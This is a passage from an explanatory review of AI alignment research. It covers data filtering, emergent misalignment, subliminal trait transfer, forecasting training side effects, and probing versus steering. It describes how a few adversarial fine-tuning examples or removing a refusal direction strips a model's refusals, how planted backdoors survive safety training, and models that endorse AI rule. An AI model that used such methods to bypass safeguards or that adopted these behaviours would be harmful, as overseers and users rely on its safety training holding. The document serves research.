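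Scores on five standard personality traits barely changed. Average performance on seven tests of general ability fell from 49% to 45% when the researchers added aligned documents to unfiltered text throughout training. With filtered text the average was 47%, but the score on school mathematics problems fell from 35% to 24%. The researchers trained only once on each mixture, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

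### What survives later training

Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training, with about 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. Before post-training, the model trained on unfiltered data was 40.5 percentage points more misaligned than the model trained on filtered data and aligned documents. Afterwards the gap was 19.3 points, about half as large. Filtering alone reduced misalignment by 13.8 points before post-training but by only 4.1 points afterwards.

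Post-training made the most aligned models worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that this happened because its safety examples mostly dealt with users' harmful requests, not with deception or power-seeking by the AI. The model trained on misaligned documents throughout started out worse than the unfiltered model but ended up better, at 26.9%. One possible reason is that early exposure to a bad behaviour makes it easier for post-training to target. But adding the same kind of documents only at the end left the final model clearly worse than the unfiltered one. A developer who tested only the base models would have ranked some of these datasets in the wrong order.

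A model can also get a low score without special documents. OLMo-3 7B, an open model of similar size, didn't have them and scored 15.2% on the same questions, about as well as the models that did.

Tice and colleagues then trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models' misalignment rates stayed roughly the same as after post-training. This was ordinary training, however, and someone who wants to undo a developer's work can choose data for that purpose. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites a finding by Qi and colleagues that training on as few as ten adversarial examples can make a model comply with requests it had learned to refuse. It also cites work by Hubinger and colleagues, who planted backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off) and found that they survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial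 training.

Safety training may be fragile because it mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. A model that has learned to begin with a refusal may behave much as it did before training once something gets it past the opening words. If so, the type of training should affect how long control lasts. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) gives early evidence that a few steps of fine-tuning may bring out a persona only superficially, while reinforcement learning on beneficial traits may entrench it. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which aims to make models more compassionate, favours documents over example conversations for making that trait last, but limited computing power prevented a clean comparison.

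### Removing dangerous knowledge

A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still contain the information, and further training can bring it out. If the model never trained on the information, an attacker has to supply it. The difference matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) concludes that filtering pre-training data gives these models safeguards that resist tampering. Tice and colleagues cite it as evidence that rigorous filtering can leave a model deeply ignorant of a chosen technical subject.

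Hacking is harder to filter out, because much of it depends on ordinary programming. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced an open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and the reinforcement-learning tasks but kept general coding. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before releasing the weights. Even so, Moonshot says the model rivals the top US models on coding, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

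That skill probably left the model with much of its ability to hack. Moonshot also built the model on the same base as its predecessor, according to Maier, and changed mainly the post-training. If so, removing material from the later stages would not have erased what the base had already learned.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. On three new ranges, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026. No open-weight model had reached that level before. The filtering therefore did not produce a model that was bad at hacking. Moonshot's stated aim, however, was only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and matching a model already released is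 compatible with that aim.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues accidentally discovered a serious side effect of fine-tuning, now known as emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned well-behaved models on programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also sometimes endorsed rule by AI, extremist politics or misogyny when asked about unrelated subjects. Other researchers have since found the same effect in several families of models, and in models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or risk-taking advice instead of insecure code.

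In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) investigated where the misbehaviour spreads. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising) to make twelve sets of harmful examples. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a model on each set and tested each copy on all twelve. Another language model scored the replies from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. A reply counted as emergent misalignment if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes gibberish.

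Misbehaviour spread more easily to other subjects than to other tasks. A model that had learned to give harmful tutoring in medicine, for example, would tend to give harmful tutoring in finance too, but would be less likely to write harmful summaries. The prompt also mattered, because an open question about a risky investment leaves much more room for a plausible but harmful reply than a request to summarise a passage of mathematics. Developers who check for side effects on only one kind of task may therefore miss them or overestimate how far they spread.

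Fine-tuning on good examples from almost any of the twelve combinations brought the rate of emergent misalignment close to zero, whichever set had caused it. However, Tice and colleagues found that adding aligned documents during pre-training did not prevent it.

Researchers disagree about why the effect is so broad. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes three explanations. The model may already contain a misaligned persona from pre-training, which the narrow data strengthens. The data may imply an intention, such as harming the user, that applies well beyond programming. Or the training process may be the cause. Some studies suggest that a model learns to misbehave in general more easily than on one subject alone, because the narrower behaviour also requires learning when not to misbehave. But research groups have used different models and training set-ups, so nobody has been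 able to test the explanations against one another.

The reported size of the effect also varies substantially with the model that judges the replies and the threshold it uses, and the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. For example, *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open model Qwen3-14B gave unsafe replies to 40.75% of prompts designed to provoke them before fine-tuning. The rate rose to 45.40% after training on insecure code and to 47.85% after training on secure code, so the flaws in the code don't explain why the model became less safe in this test.

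### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, can change a model through data in which a person would find nothing wrong, unlike the visibly flawed data that leads to emergent misalignment. A "teacher" model that favours owls generates sequences of numbers. The researchers remove anything that might refer to the preference, then fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names owls more often than it did before. Students of a misaligned teacher can become misaligned in the same way.

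The choice of training data can have a very large effect on a model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 8,747 examples that appeared unrelated to Ronald Reagan after both people and language models had screened them. Training raised the rate at which the model named Reagan as its favourite leader from 9.4% to 98.4%.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, explain this as the sum of many tiny effects. For a prompt p and a reply r, they calculate a preference gap,

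G = log P(r | biased instruction, p) − average of log P(r | neutral instruction, p),

which measures how much more likely the instruction to favour owls makes that reply. Suppose the teacher writes "417" with probability 0.012 under the owl instruction and 0.010 otherwise. The gap is log(0.012/0.010), or about 0.18, and nobody could detect it by looking at the number 417. But the teacher's replies have a positive gap on average, because it generated them under the owl instruction. If the student started with the same weights, it has the same faint association between owls and 417. Training it to write such numbers therefore moves it slightly towards the state that the instruction would have produced.

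An example's gap only weakly predicted the effect of one training step on that example, with a correlation of 0.05 to 0.27. But when Liu and colleagues sorted the examples into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group, the correlation between a group's average gap and the student's movement after 200 steps was 0.77 to 0.85. Transfer was much weaker between different models, as the explanation predicts, because a different model may not share the teacher's associations.

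Askin and colleagues separated the teacher model's effect from that of the data. In one of their methods, the student writes its own replies and the teacher only scores how likely each token is. Misalignment still passed to the student, and more strongly than when the student imitated the teacher's text. Changing the data altered how much misalignment the student acquired, but the teacher determined which subjects and tasks the misalignment affected most. A developer who trains on another model's outputs or scores therefore needs to know how that model behaves, in addition to screening the text.

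Liu and colleagues reduced the transfer by adding a penalty during training whenever the student moved too far in the direction of the trait. This cut the share of misaligned replies from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the number task. But to calculate the direction, they had to know which trait to look for.

### Predicting the result before training

If developers could forecast these side effects, they could change the data before creating a misbehaving model. Wang and colleagues tried to do this by simulating the effect of training. They ran the untrained-on examples through the original model, recorded the activations at the last token of each, and averaged them:

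h_data = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n.

They then asked the model test questions while adding a multiple of this average to its activations,

h_new = h + α × h_data,

and recorded its answers. This works like steering, except that the added direction comes from a dataset and not from a chosen concept. For Qwen3-14B, it took 18% to 27% of the computing time of real fine-tuning.

| Favourite named | Before training | Forecast | After training |
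|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are good. The third has the right direction but badly underestimates the change, and the fourth is completely wrong. Fine-tuning on ordinary data had lowered the preference for New York even further, to 0.8%. Perhaps the method detected that the biased data pushed the model towards New York, but missed a larger effect of fine-tuning in general. The comparison also makes the method look more accurate than it would be in practice, because Wang and colleagues tried a range of values for α and reported the best result. A developer who has not yet trained the model can't know which value will work best.

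In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and excessive agreement with users. This produced more than 5,000 questions of the form "would training this model on this dataset significantly increase this failure?" An increase counted only if it was also larger than the model's usual drift after harmless fine-tuning.

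Chen and colleagues' forecaster has an AI agent inspect the dataset and score how consistently the data would push a model towards a particular failure, and how strongly they push towards misbehaviour of any kind. A simple statistical formula combines these scores with how often that failure appeared after training in earlier cases and how often the model already shows it. Chen and colleagues tested the forecaster on the five most capable models and on datasets it had not encountered.

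Given one case in which the failure increased and one in which it did not, the forecaster assigns the first a higher probability about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Leading language models that just read a sample of the data and gave a probability did so between 48% and 65% of the time. Models that forecast the effect of training on themselves did slightly worse than chance. The new forecaster's probabilities had an average squared error of 0.134. Failures increased in about 22% of the test cases, so always forecasting 22% would have given an error of about 0.172. The forecasts are therefore informative but leave a lot of uncertainty.

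Chen and colleagues then used the forecasts to choose which examples to delete from 1,000 ordinary chatbot conversations, all of which had passed content moderation. On multiple-choice tests, this method produced the smallest increase in misalignment for all four models, though it tied for smallest on one. Results were mixed when they compared it with deleting the same number of examples at random.

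The benefit of filtering was also unclear in open conversation. An automated auditor held long exchanges with GPT-4.1 and scored any worrying behaviour. Training on all the conversations raised the score by 0.13 and training on the filtered set by 0.09, but the margins of error overlapped. The forecaster had learned from multiple-choice results, which may not carry over to open conversation. It had also learned to assess whole datasets, while filtering requires assessing each example.

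### Controlling a model without understanding it

None of the successes with training data depended on knowing how the resulting model works. Tice and colleagues changed the documents, ran the usual training procedure and counted how often the model chose the aligned option. Gradient descent found the weights, so nobody had to know which of them produced that choice. Influence functions require access to the weights, but a developer can still calculate that a document made a reply more likely without knowing what any weight or activation represents.

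Developers find only the side effects they test for. Someone who fine-tunes a model on insecure code and then checks the code it writes has no reason to ask it about politics. Examining the model's activations might reveal such side effects earlier. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on test questions, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, could predict how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* cites several studies that found directions for persona traits in a model's activations. These directions appear early in training, persist, and play a part in emergent misalignment, so developers might monitor them during training.

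It is not yet clear how much this would add. Wang and colleagues' forecasts used the model's activations and Chen and colleagues' did not, but they predicted different things on different data, so we can't tell from their results which approach is better. Unlike using activations, reading the dataset works even for commercial models whose weights are secret. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises existing explanations of emergent misalignment for relying on complicated and subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals.

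Researchers have also tried to use features to control what a model learns. BLOCK-EM, a method from Liu and colleagues, constrains selected sparse-autoencoder features during fine-tuning. It suppressed emergent misalignment in short training runs, but the misbehaviour returned in longer ones, apparently because the model had learned to produce it in another way.

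## Does finding a concept inside a model give control over it?

Researchers can sometimes detect a concept almost perfectly in a model's activations and still fail to control the model's behaviour with it. Changing a concept in the activations to change behaviour is called steering, and it works for some behaviours, including refusals and the formatting of answers. A hospital that found a signal for "emergency" inside a chatbot could turn it up whenever the chatbot overlooked an emergency, but this might not change the chatbot's response.

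### Detecting along a direction and pushing along it

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a number, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(concept | h) = σ(w·h + b),

where h is the list of activations and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until the probability is high for examples that contain the concept and low for the rest. The numbers in w form a direction among the activations. Steering adds a direction d to the activations while the model runs:

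h ← h + αd,

where α sets the strength of the push. The inference under test is that a direction which detects a concept well will also work as d.

Steering along a direction found by a probe can fail because the model doesn't use that direction. Suppose a later layer computes a score r·h from the activation h, and this score decides whether a chatbot recommends an ambulance. Steering adds αd to h, where d is the probe's direction and α is the steering strength, so the score changes by α(r·d). Suppose also that h consists of two numbers, both 1 in an emergency and 0 otherwise, but the score depends only on the second, so r = (0, 1). A probe that reads only the first number is always right, yet adding to that number doesn't change the score. The probe is trained only on activations and their labels, so its training doesn't depend on r.

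The best direction for detecting a concept may not be the best one for changing it, because a probe also has to correct for noise. Let c be 1 for a positive film review and −1 for a negative one, let n be how formal the writing is, and suppose the model stores h = (c + n, n). The first number alone is unreliable, because a formal negative review can look like an informal positive one. Subtracting the second number from the first gives c exactly, so w = (1, −1) is a perfect probe. Positive and negative reviews differ on average only in the first number, so raising that number alone would make the review more positive without changing its formality. Pushing along w would make the review more positive but also less formal, because it lowers the second number too.

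Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations with and without the concept, Σ describes how the activations vary within each group, I is the identity matrix and ∝ means "is proportional to". A small λ corrects fully for noise, but as λ grows, the direction approaches that of the difference between the averages. In the review example, if n has a variance of 1, the direction is close to (1, −1) when λ is near 0, equal to (2, −1) when λ is 1, and close to (1, 0) when λ is very large.

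The directions were compared at equal side effects, measured by how much each push changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences. In three models with 8 to 12 billion weights, the best directions for steering towards truthfulness or positive sentiment were closer to the difference between the average activations for the two groups of labelled examples than the best detectors were. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. Using this difference to steer takes little extra work in these cases, since anyone with the labelled examples for a probe can also calculate it.

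### Code fences and invented countries

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, studied Gemma 2-2B, a small open model from Google, and found one behaviour where detection gave control and one where it did not. In the first case, the model always wraps data in a code fence when asked for JSON, a format that software can read. The fence is the set of marks that tell a chat window to display text as code. The model's output step holds a row of weights for every token, and multiplying that row by the final activations gives the token's score. Galeone and colleagues subtracted the row for the fence from the row for the opening brace of the data, which gave a direction that separated fenced from unfenced answers. Adding this direction in layers 20 to 25 removed the fence every time and left the answers correct, although the added vector was only 0.6% as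 large as the activations. None of 100 random directions had any effect.

This is a favourable case for steering because the direction comes from the weights that determine whether the first token is a fence or a brace, so pushing along it is close to choosing that token by hand. Galeone and colleagues also built a direction from the activations on fenced and unfenced answers, and it was nearly perpendicular to the one that worked.

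The other behaviour was inventing facts. When asked for the capital of Norlandia, a country that doesn't exist, the model usually makes one up. From layer 5 onwards, a probe could distinguish 50 questions about invented things from 50 about real ones with an AUROC of 1.000. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

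To compare detection with control, they measured the cosine between two directions,

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Unrelated directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02, because it has 2,304 activations at each position. The detection direction, built from the output weights of cautious opening words minus those of confident ones, had a cosine of 0.12 with a refusal direction built in the same way from other words. Three more models gave values between 0.13 and 0.20, and Galeone and colleagues treat this consistency as a sign of how language models are organised.

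The word lists may explain it instead. Both directions favour "I" and disfavour "The", while "It" counts for one and against the other. If the weights for different words were unrelated and equally large, this overlap alone would give a cosine of about 0.11 in any model. A second detector, built from activations without choosing any words, is better evidence for the gap. It also detected invented things perfectly, and its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.06.

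Steering with that second detector made the model refuse less and invent more answers. Strengthening a sparse-autoencoder feature that responded to unknown names, by up to 50 times, did not change how often the model refused. The detection direction built from words did give some control, since it cut invented answers from about 70% to 40% and caused no refusals on 50 real questions.

Galeone and colleagues then turned this direction 15 degrees towards refusal and tried it on new questions. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible invented ones, such as the Treaty of Valmora. The model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions. It isn't clear how much the turn contributed, because they give no results for the unturned direction on these questions. In a pilot with 20 invented names, the unturned direction produced 17 refusals and the turned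 one produced 18.

A perfect probe score may also overstate what the model has computed. The size of a name's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it before any layer has run, was enough to classify 83% of the questions correctly. The probe is therefore probably detecting, in part, how rare a name is. Galeone and colleagues point out that their detectors also separate obscure real things from famous ones, but rarity would explain that too.

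### Can the angle predict which behaviours respond?

The cosine between a detector built from activations and the direction that steers a behaviour is quick to calculate, but Galeone and colleagues found that it doesn't show in advance which behaviours people can steer. It was near chance both for code fences, which are easy to steer, and for invented facts, which are not. A separate code-fence cosine of 1 came from comparing a direction with itself.

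There is also no single detection direction to measure from. The two detectors of invented things both worked almost perfectly, but the cosine between them was only 0.11. Llama 3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, refused every question about invented things even though the cosine between its detection and refusal directions was 0.20, so some other route must connect detection to refusal in that model.

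The two behaviours did differ in how well the direction that steers them also detects them. Its AUROC was about 1 for code fences and about 0.7 for invented facts. But researchers can only run this check once they have a direction that steers, so they still have to search for one.

### Where to push

To steer a model, researchers must choose a layer as well as a direction, and they often pick the layer where a probe works best. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested this habit on models that accept text, sound and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a probe for emotions worked best at the last of 28 layers. Pushing towards joy at that layer added 0.02 to the probability that a separate classifier found joy in the model's text, the same as a random push. Pushing at four middle layers added 0.55.

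That 26-fold difference compares one layer with four. A single push at layer 18 gave 0.15, with a margin of error that just included zero. A weak effect at the last layer is also unsurprising, because no later layer can process the change. Across three models, though, the best layer for steering was between about half and three-quarters of the way through, while the best layer for detection ranged from less than a third of the way through to the end.

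In 2023, Hase and colleagues found a similar mismatch for facts stored in a model's weights. To locate a fact by causal tracing, researchers scramble the activations for its subject, restore them one layer at a time, and see which restoration brings back the right answer. Hase and colleagues then edited the weights of different layers to make the model give a new answer. The tracing result for a layer barely predicted how well editing that layer worked, and edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had not located the fact. This is more surprising than the failure of a probe, because tracing is itself an intervention. It showed that certain activations matter for producing a fact, but it did not reliably show which weights to change.

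### Missed medical hazards

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to steer two models towards correct answers about patient safety. They gave the models 400 messages about patients and asked what to do. Physicians had judged that 144 of the messages contained a hazard, such as an overdose or a dangerous combination of drugs. A reply counted as detecting the hazard if it included a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

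Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, detected 65 of the hazards, or 45%. A probe on its activations separated hazardous from benign messages with an AUROC of 98.2%. Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has nearly perfect knowledge of the hazards but often fails to act on it. They tried four ways of correcting this:

- In Steerling-8B, the model with a built-in concept layer, they overrode the strengths of the 20 concepts most closely associated with each kind of hazard.
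- In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer and held the 20 features most associated with hazards at their average level in detected cases.
- They subtracted Qwen's average activations on missed hazards from those on detected hazards and added the resulting direction at layer 22. They call this activation patching, although it adds a direction and does not copy activations from another run.
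- They added a "truthfulness separator vector" at layer 23, which they calculated with the same formula.

| Change to the model | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B, random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, sparse-autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
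| Qwen, activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, truthfulness vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, truthfulness vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The truthfulness vector at strength 10 gave the best result, but it left 60 of the 79 missed hazards uncorrected. The improvement is probably a real effect, because a strong push in a random direction did more harm than good. However, Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at strength 10. They also calculated the vector from the same cases they tested it on, which favours the method. The counts cover only hazards, so they don't show how many benign messages the push turned into false alarms.

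### Did the model know about the hazards?

The steering results matter most if Qwen's activations really contained near-perfect knowledge of the hazards, and the design of the experiment leaves this in doubt. The messages came from two sources. A physician wrote 200 of them, and the other 200 were real messages from Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The physician's messages included 132 of the 144 hazards but only 68 of the 256 benign cases. A detector that recognised who had written a message, and understood no medicine, would therefore achieve

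AUROC = ½ × (1 + 132/144 − 68/256) ≈ 0.83.

The probe did better than that, so it must have detected something else as well, perhaps only words like "overdose". Its AUROC was already 0.96 at the first layer, before the model had done much processing. Testing the probe on the physician's messages alone would remove the difference in source.

Basu and colleagues subtract 45% from 98% to get a "knowledge-action gap" of 53 percentage points, but the two figures measure different things. The 98% is an AUROC, which measures how well a detector ranks cases, while the 45% is a detection rate that depends on a list of accepted phrases. When they accepted more phrasings, such as advice to contact "the patient's healthcare provider", Qwen's detection rate rose to 73%. Another 37 of the physician's hazards concerned privacy or whether patients were taking their prescriptions, where a good reply might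 not mention a doctor or an ambulance.

The sparse autoencoder was poorly trained. Basu and colleagues trained it on 62,662 token activations, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 candidate features. On average, 1,455 features were active at once, about ten times the usual maximum. Holding random features at fixed levels also changed no detections, and neither did doubling the strength of the hazard features. Replacing a layer's activations with an imperfect reconstruction would normally change at least a few answers, so the edit may not have taken effect properly. Even if it did, these null results are weak evidence of what a well-trained autoencoder could do.

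Before steering, Steerling-8B barely distinguished hazards from benign messages, flagging 35% of the hazards and 30% of the benign messages. Its steering results look much like chance. If it had answered the physician's hazards again, with the same 36% chance of detecting each one, it would have corrected about 30 misses and lost about 30 detections. Setting random concepts to zero corrected 26 misses and lost 29 detections.

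In the experiment, adding one direction corrected a minority of Qwen's mistakes. The probe may have detected a message's source and wording more than its danger, so the result doesn't show that steering failed even though the model had near-perfect knowledge of which messages were dangerous.

### Information that a model has not learned to use

The same doubt affects a larger study of how detection and steering develop during training. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, used Pythia, a family of research models whose developers published the weights from many points in training. Xun took six models, with 160 million to 12 billion weights, at eight points each. At each of the 48 combinations, Xun trained probes to detect information about the right answer to simple questions, then pushed the activations along the probes' directions. The effect is

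z = (e − m) / s,

where e is the average change in the right answer's lead over its closest rival, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of that change for random directions.

Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.990, even after only 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Yet in 43 of the 48 combinations, z stayed between −2 and 2, so steering had no clear effect. About two combinations would fall outside that range by chance. Of the five that did, four were in the first 2,000 steps, and in those steering made the right answer less likely. The only clear improvement, in the largest model at step 8,000, had disappeared by step 16,000.

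At the start of training, the largest model's own answers were barely better than guesses (AUROC 0.524), so the probe must have detected something in the text that the model had not yet learned to use. By the end, its answers had reached 0.909, so it had learned to use some relevant information, but pushing along the probe's direction still didn't help. Perhaps the model used that information through a different direction, as in the example where a score depended on only one of two identical numbers.

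Xun pushed each model at one place and along one kind of direction, and defends this as the fairest test of whether a direction that detects a concept can also steer the model. Stronger pushes made no difference, but the measurements were too coarse to reveal small effects. The largest effect was 0.016, while random pushes typically changed the answer score by about 0.03 in the two biggest models. A repeat with two sizes of OLMo-2, another open model, showed the same pattern more weakly.

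Sometimes steering fails because the behaviour has little to do with the concept. People tend to take more risks after losing money on paper than after settling the loss. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a direction in Google's Gemma 3 4B that separated paper from settled outcomes, including in new prompts. Steering along it did not change the typical bet at any strength they tried. But the language models they tested had not reliably shown the human pattern before steering, so there may have been no link between the concept and the bets. When they instead asked Gemma to label each outcome as paper or settled, steering towards "settled" raised the share of that label from 14.0% to 19.8%, and steering the other way lowered it to 12.0%.

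### Changing only the intended behaviour

Steering a model to change one behaviour may change other things too. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose that developers measure these side effects separately, as one part of a four-part "controllability profile". They use "controllability" to mean steering. They tried the profile on implicit toxicity in two models that accept images and text, LlavaGuard and Qwen3.5. Implicit toxicity includes messages in which an image and a text each look innocent but are harmful together.

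| Question | LlavaGuard | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Can a probe detect the harm? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the signal depend on image and text together? | Largely, with the right probe | Hardly |
| Do edits to features change the signal? | Yes | Yes, but erratically |
| Can an edit spare harmless messages? | Yes, in a narrow range | No such edit found |

Asking the second question showed that a probe on Qwen3.5 was misleading. The probe was right 88% of the time on new groups of examples. For messages with implicit harm, it gave the implicit-harm label an average probability of 0.81, which became 0.82 when Park and colleagues removed the image. The probe was relying on the text alone, so it had not found a signal for the combination of text and image.

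The two models differed most on the fourth question. In LlavaGuard, suppressing one sparse-autoencoder feature removed the signal for implicit harm but also made harmless messages look openly toxic. Suppressing four to eight features removed the signal without affecting harmless messages, but suppressing more caused problems again. In Qwen3.5, small edits left both the signal and harmless messages intact, while larger edits disrupted both.

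The "signal" in these tests was the output of a classifier that Park and colleagues had trained on the same features they were editing, so large changes in it were easy to produce. The edit changed LlavaGuard's replies much less. On 200 harmless-looking image-text pairs that tend to draw unsafe replies, it lowered the share of unsafe replies from 95.5% to 92.0% according to one AI judge, and from 91.0% to 83.5% according to another. The edit caused no failures on 200 safe pairs.

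An intervention that strongly reduces one behavior can also change others. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) tried to stop Llama-3-8B from agreeing with whatever the user believes. The model would agree that cats are better than dogs, and also that dogs are better than cats. Buchan took the model's average activations before disagreement, subtracted those before agreement, and added the difference while the model ran. This reduced sycophantic agreement by 89%, but it also reduced agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. A test that used only opinions and false statements would have missed this side effect.

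The activations for empty and factual agreement lay in largely separate regions, so they contained information that could distinguish the two. But Buchan's direction overlapped equally with both. A method that used the difference might do better, and Buchan does not claim that steering is limited in principle.

### Where steering works

The best-known success is refusal. Galeone and colleagues cite work by Arditi and colleagues, who in 2024 took the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. This direction d separates the two kinds of request. Removing it from the activations,

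h ← h − (d·h)d, with d scaled to length 1,

also stops the model from refusing. Here the inference from detection to control holds, and with a direction that takes only two averages to calculate. Refusal may be easy to steer for the same reason as code fences, since a model usually commits to either within its first few words.

Guide Labs designed Steerling-8B so that the directions for its concepts would already be part of the computation. To steer towards a concept, Madsen and colleagues add its direction to the activations from a chosen layer onwards. They set the strength separately for each concept, so that the largest increase in any token's score is the same for every concept. Subtracting a direction to suppress a concept also raises the scores of tokens that point the opposite way. Suppressing "academic and commercial publishing" in this way promoted unrelated words such as "breakpoints",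 so Madsen and colleagues lower only the scores of tokens that the concept's direction would raise.

Guide Labs tested steering on 100 concepts with 20 prompts each (Nguyen, 2026, *Steering Interpretable Language Models*). A language model scored how strongly each output expressed the concept and how well it read. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371.

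Madsen and colleagues later compared steering against a prompt that names and describes the concept, using a version of the model from late in pre-training. Both scores run from 0 to 2, and the combined score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
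| Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly, but the prompt gave a better result overall. Madsen and colleagues concluded that this version did not steer reliably, and attributed this to the lack of steering during training.

These results are compatible with Steerling-8B's failure on the medical messages. Making a text mention landlords mostly requires making certain words more likely, whereas recognising a dangerous pair of drugs requires a correct judgement about a particular patient. Nguyen also describes Steerling-8B as a base model that was not trained to follow instructions, which the medical task required. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) presents suppressing concepts as a way to fix harmful outputs, such as instructions for making explosives, but that example is closer to steering a topic than to correcting a judgement.

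### What a failed edit rules out

Defenders of steering can reply that most of the failures involved adding one direction at one layer, and that a better intervention might have worked. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) reports that concepts that seem impossible to steer can become completely steerable after subtle changes in how researchers extract the direction. Steering Qwen2.5-Omni would also have looked like a failure if researchers had tried only the last layer, where the effect was weak, and not the middle layers.

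More elaborate methods don't always help. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports on seven ways of choosing a direction to make a model answer more questions correctly, none of which consistently raised the success rate on new questions. One used reinforcement learning to find the direction. The reward rose during training, but on 12 new tasks, pushing the model in that direction worked no better than a random push of the same size. With so few tasks, a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed.

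The effect of steering may also depend on the kind of mistake a model makes. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "unknown" while the models answered factual questions. Steering made a model say "I don't know" more often, by 18 to 44 percentage points when its wrong answer varied from one attempt to the next, but by only 2 to 5 points when it gave the same wrong answer almost every time. Steering rarely produced a correct answer, even on questions that the model had answered correctly in another attempt.

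## What does it mean for a model to be safe in its interactions?

Training and steering change what a model does. Whether its behaviour harms anyone also depends on where and how the model is used, so engineers normally judge safety for one use at a time. Developers of language models can't foresee every use, so they mostly test the model by itself. Researchers disagree about how much those tests can show.

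### Hazards, harm and acceptable risk

Safety engineering began around 1950, in response to the dangers of space flight and some weapons. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) defines a hazard, the field's basic concept, as a situation that could give rise to harm. For example, a syringe pump running at the wrong rate is a hazard, and any resulting injury to the patient is the harm. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. Engineers trace each hazard back to possible causes, such as a sticking valve, and add controls until the risk is acceptable.

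Suppose a hospital's chatbot recommends pump settings and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong. A nurse catches 95% of the errors, and an alarm on the pump catches 90% of those the nurse misses. The share of infusions that run at the wrong rate is

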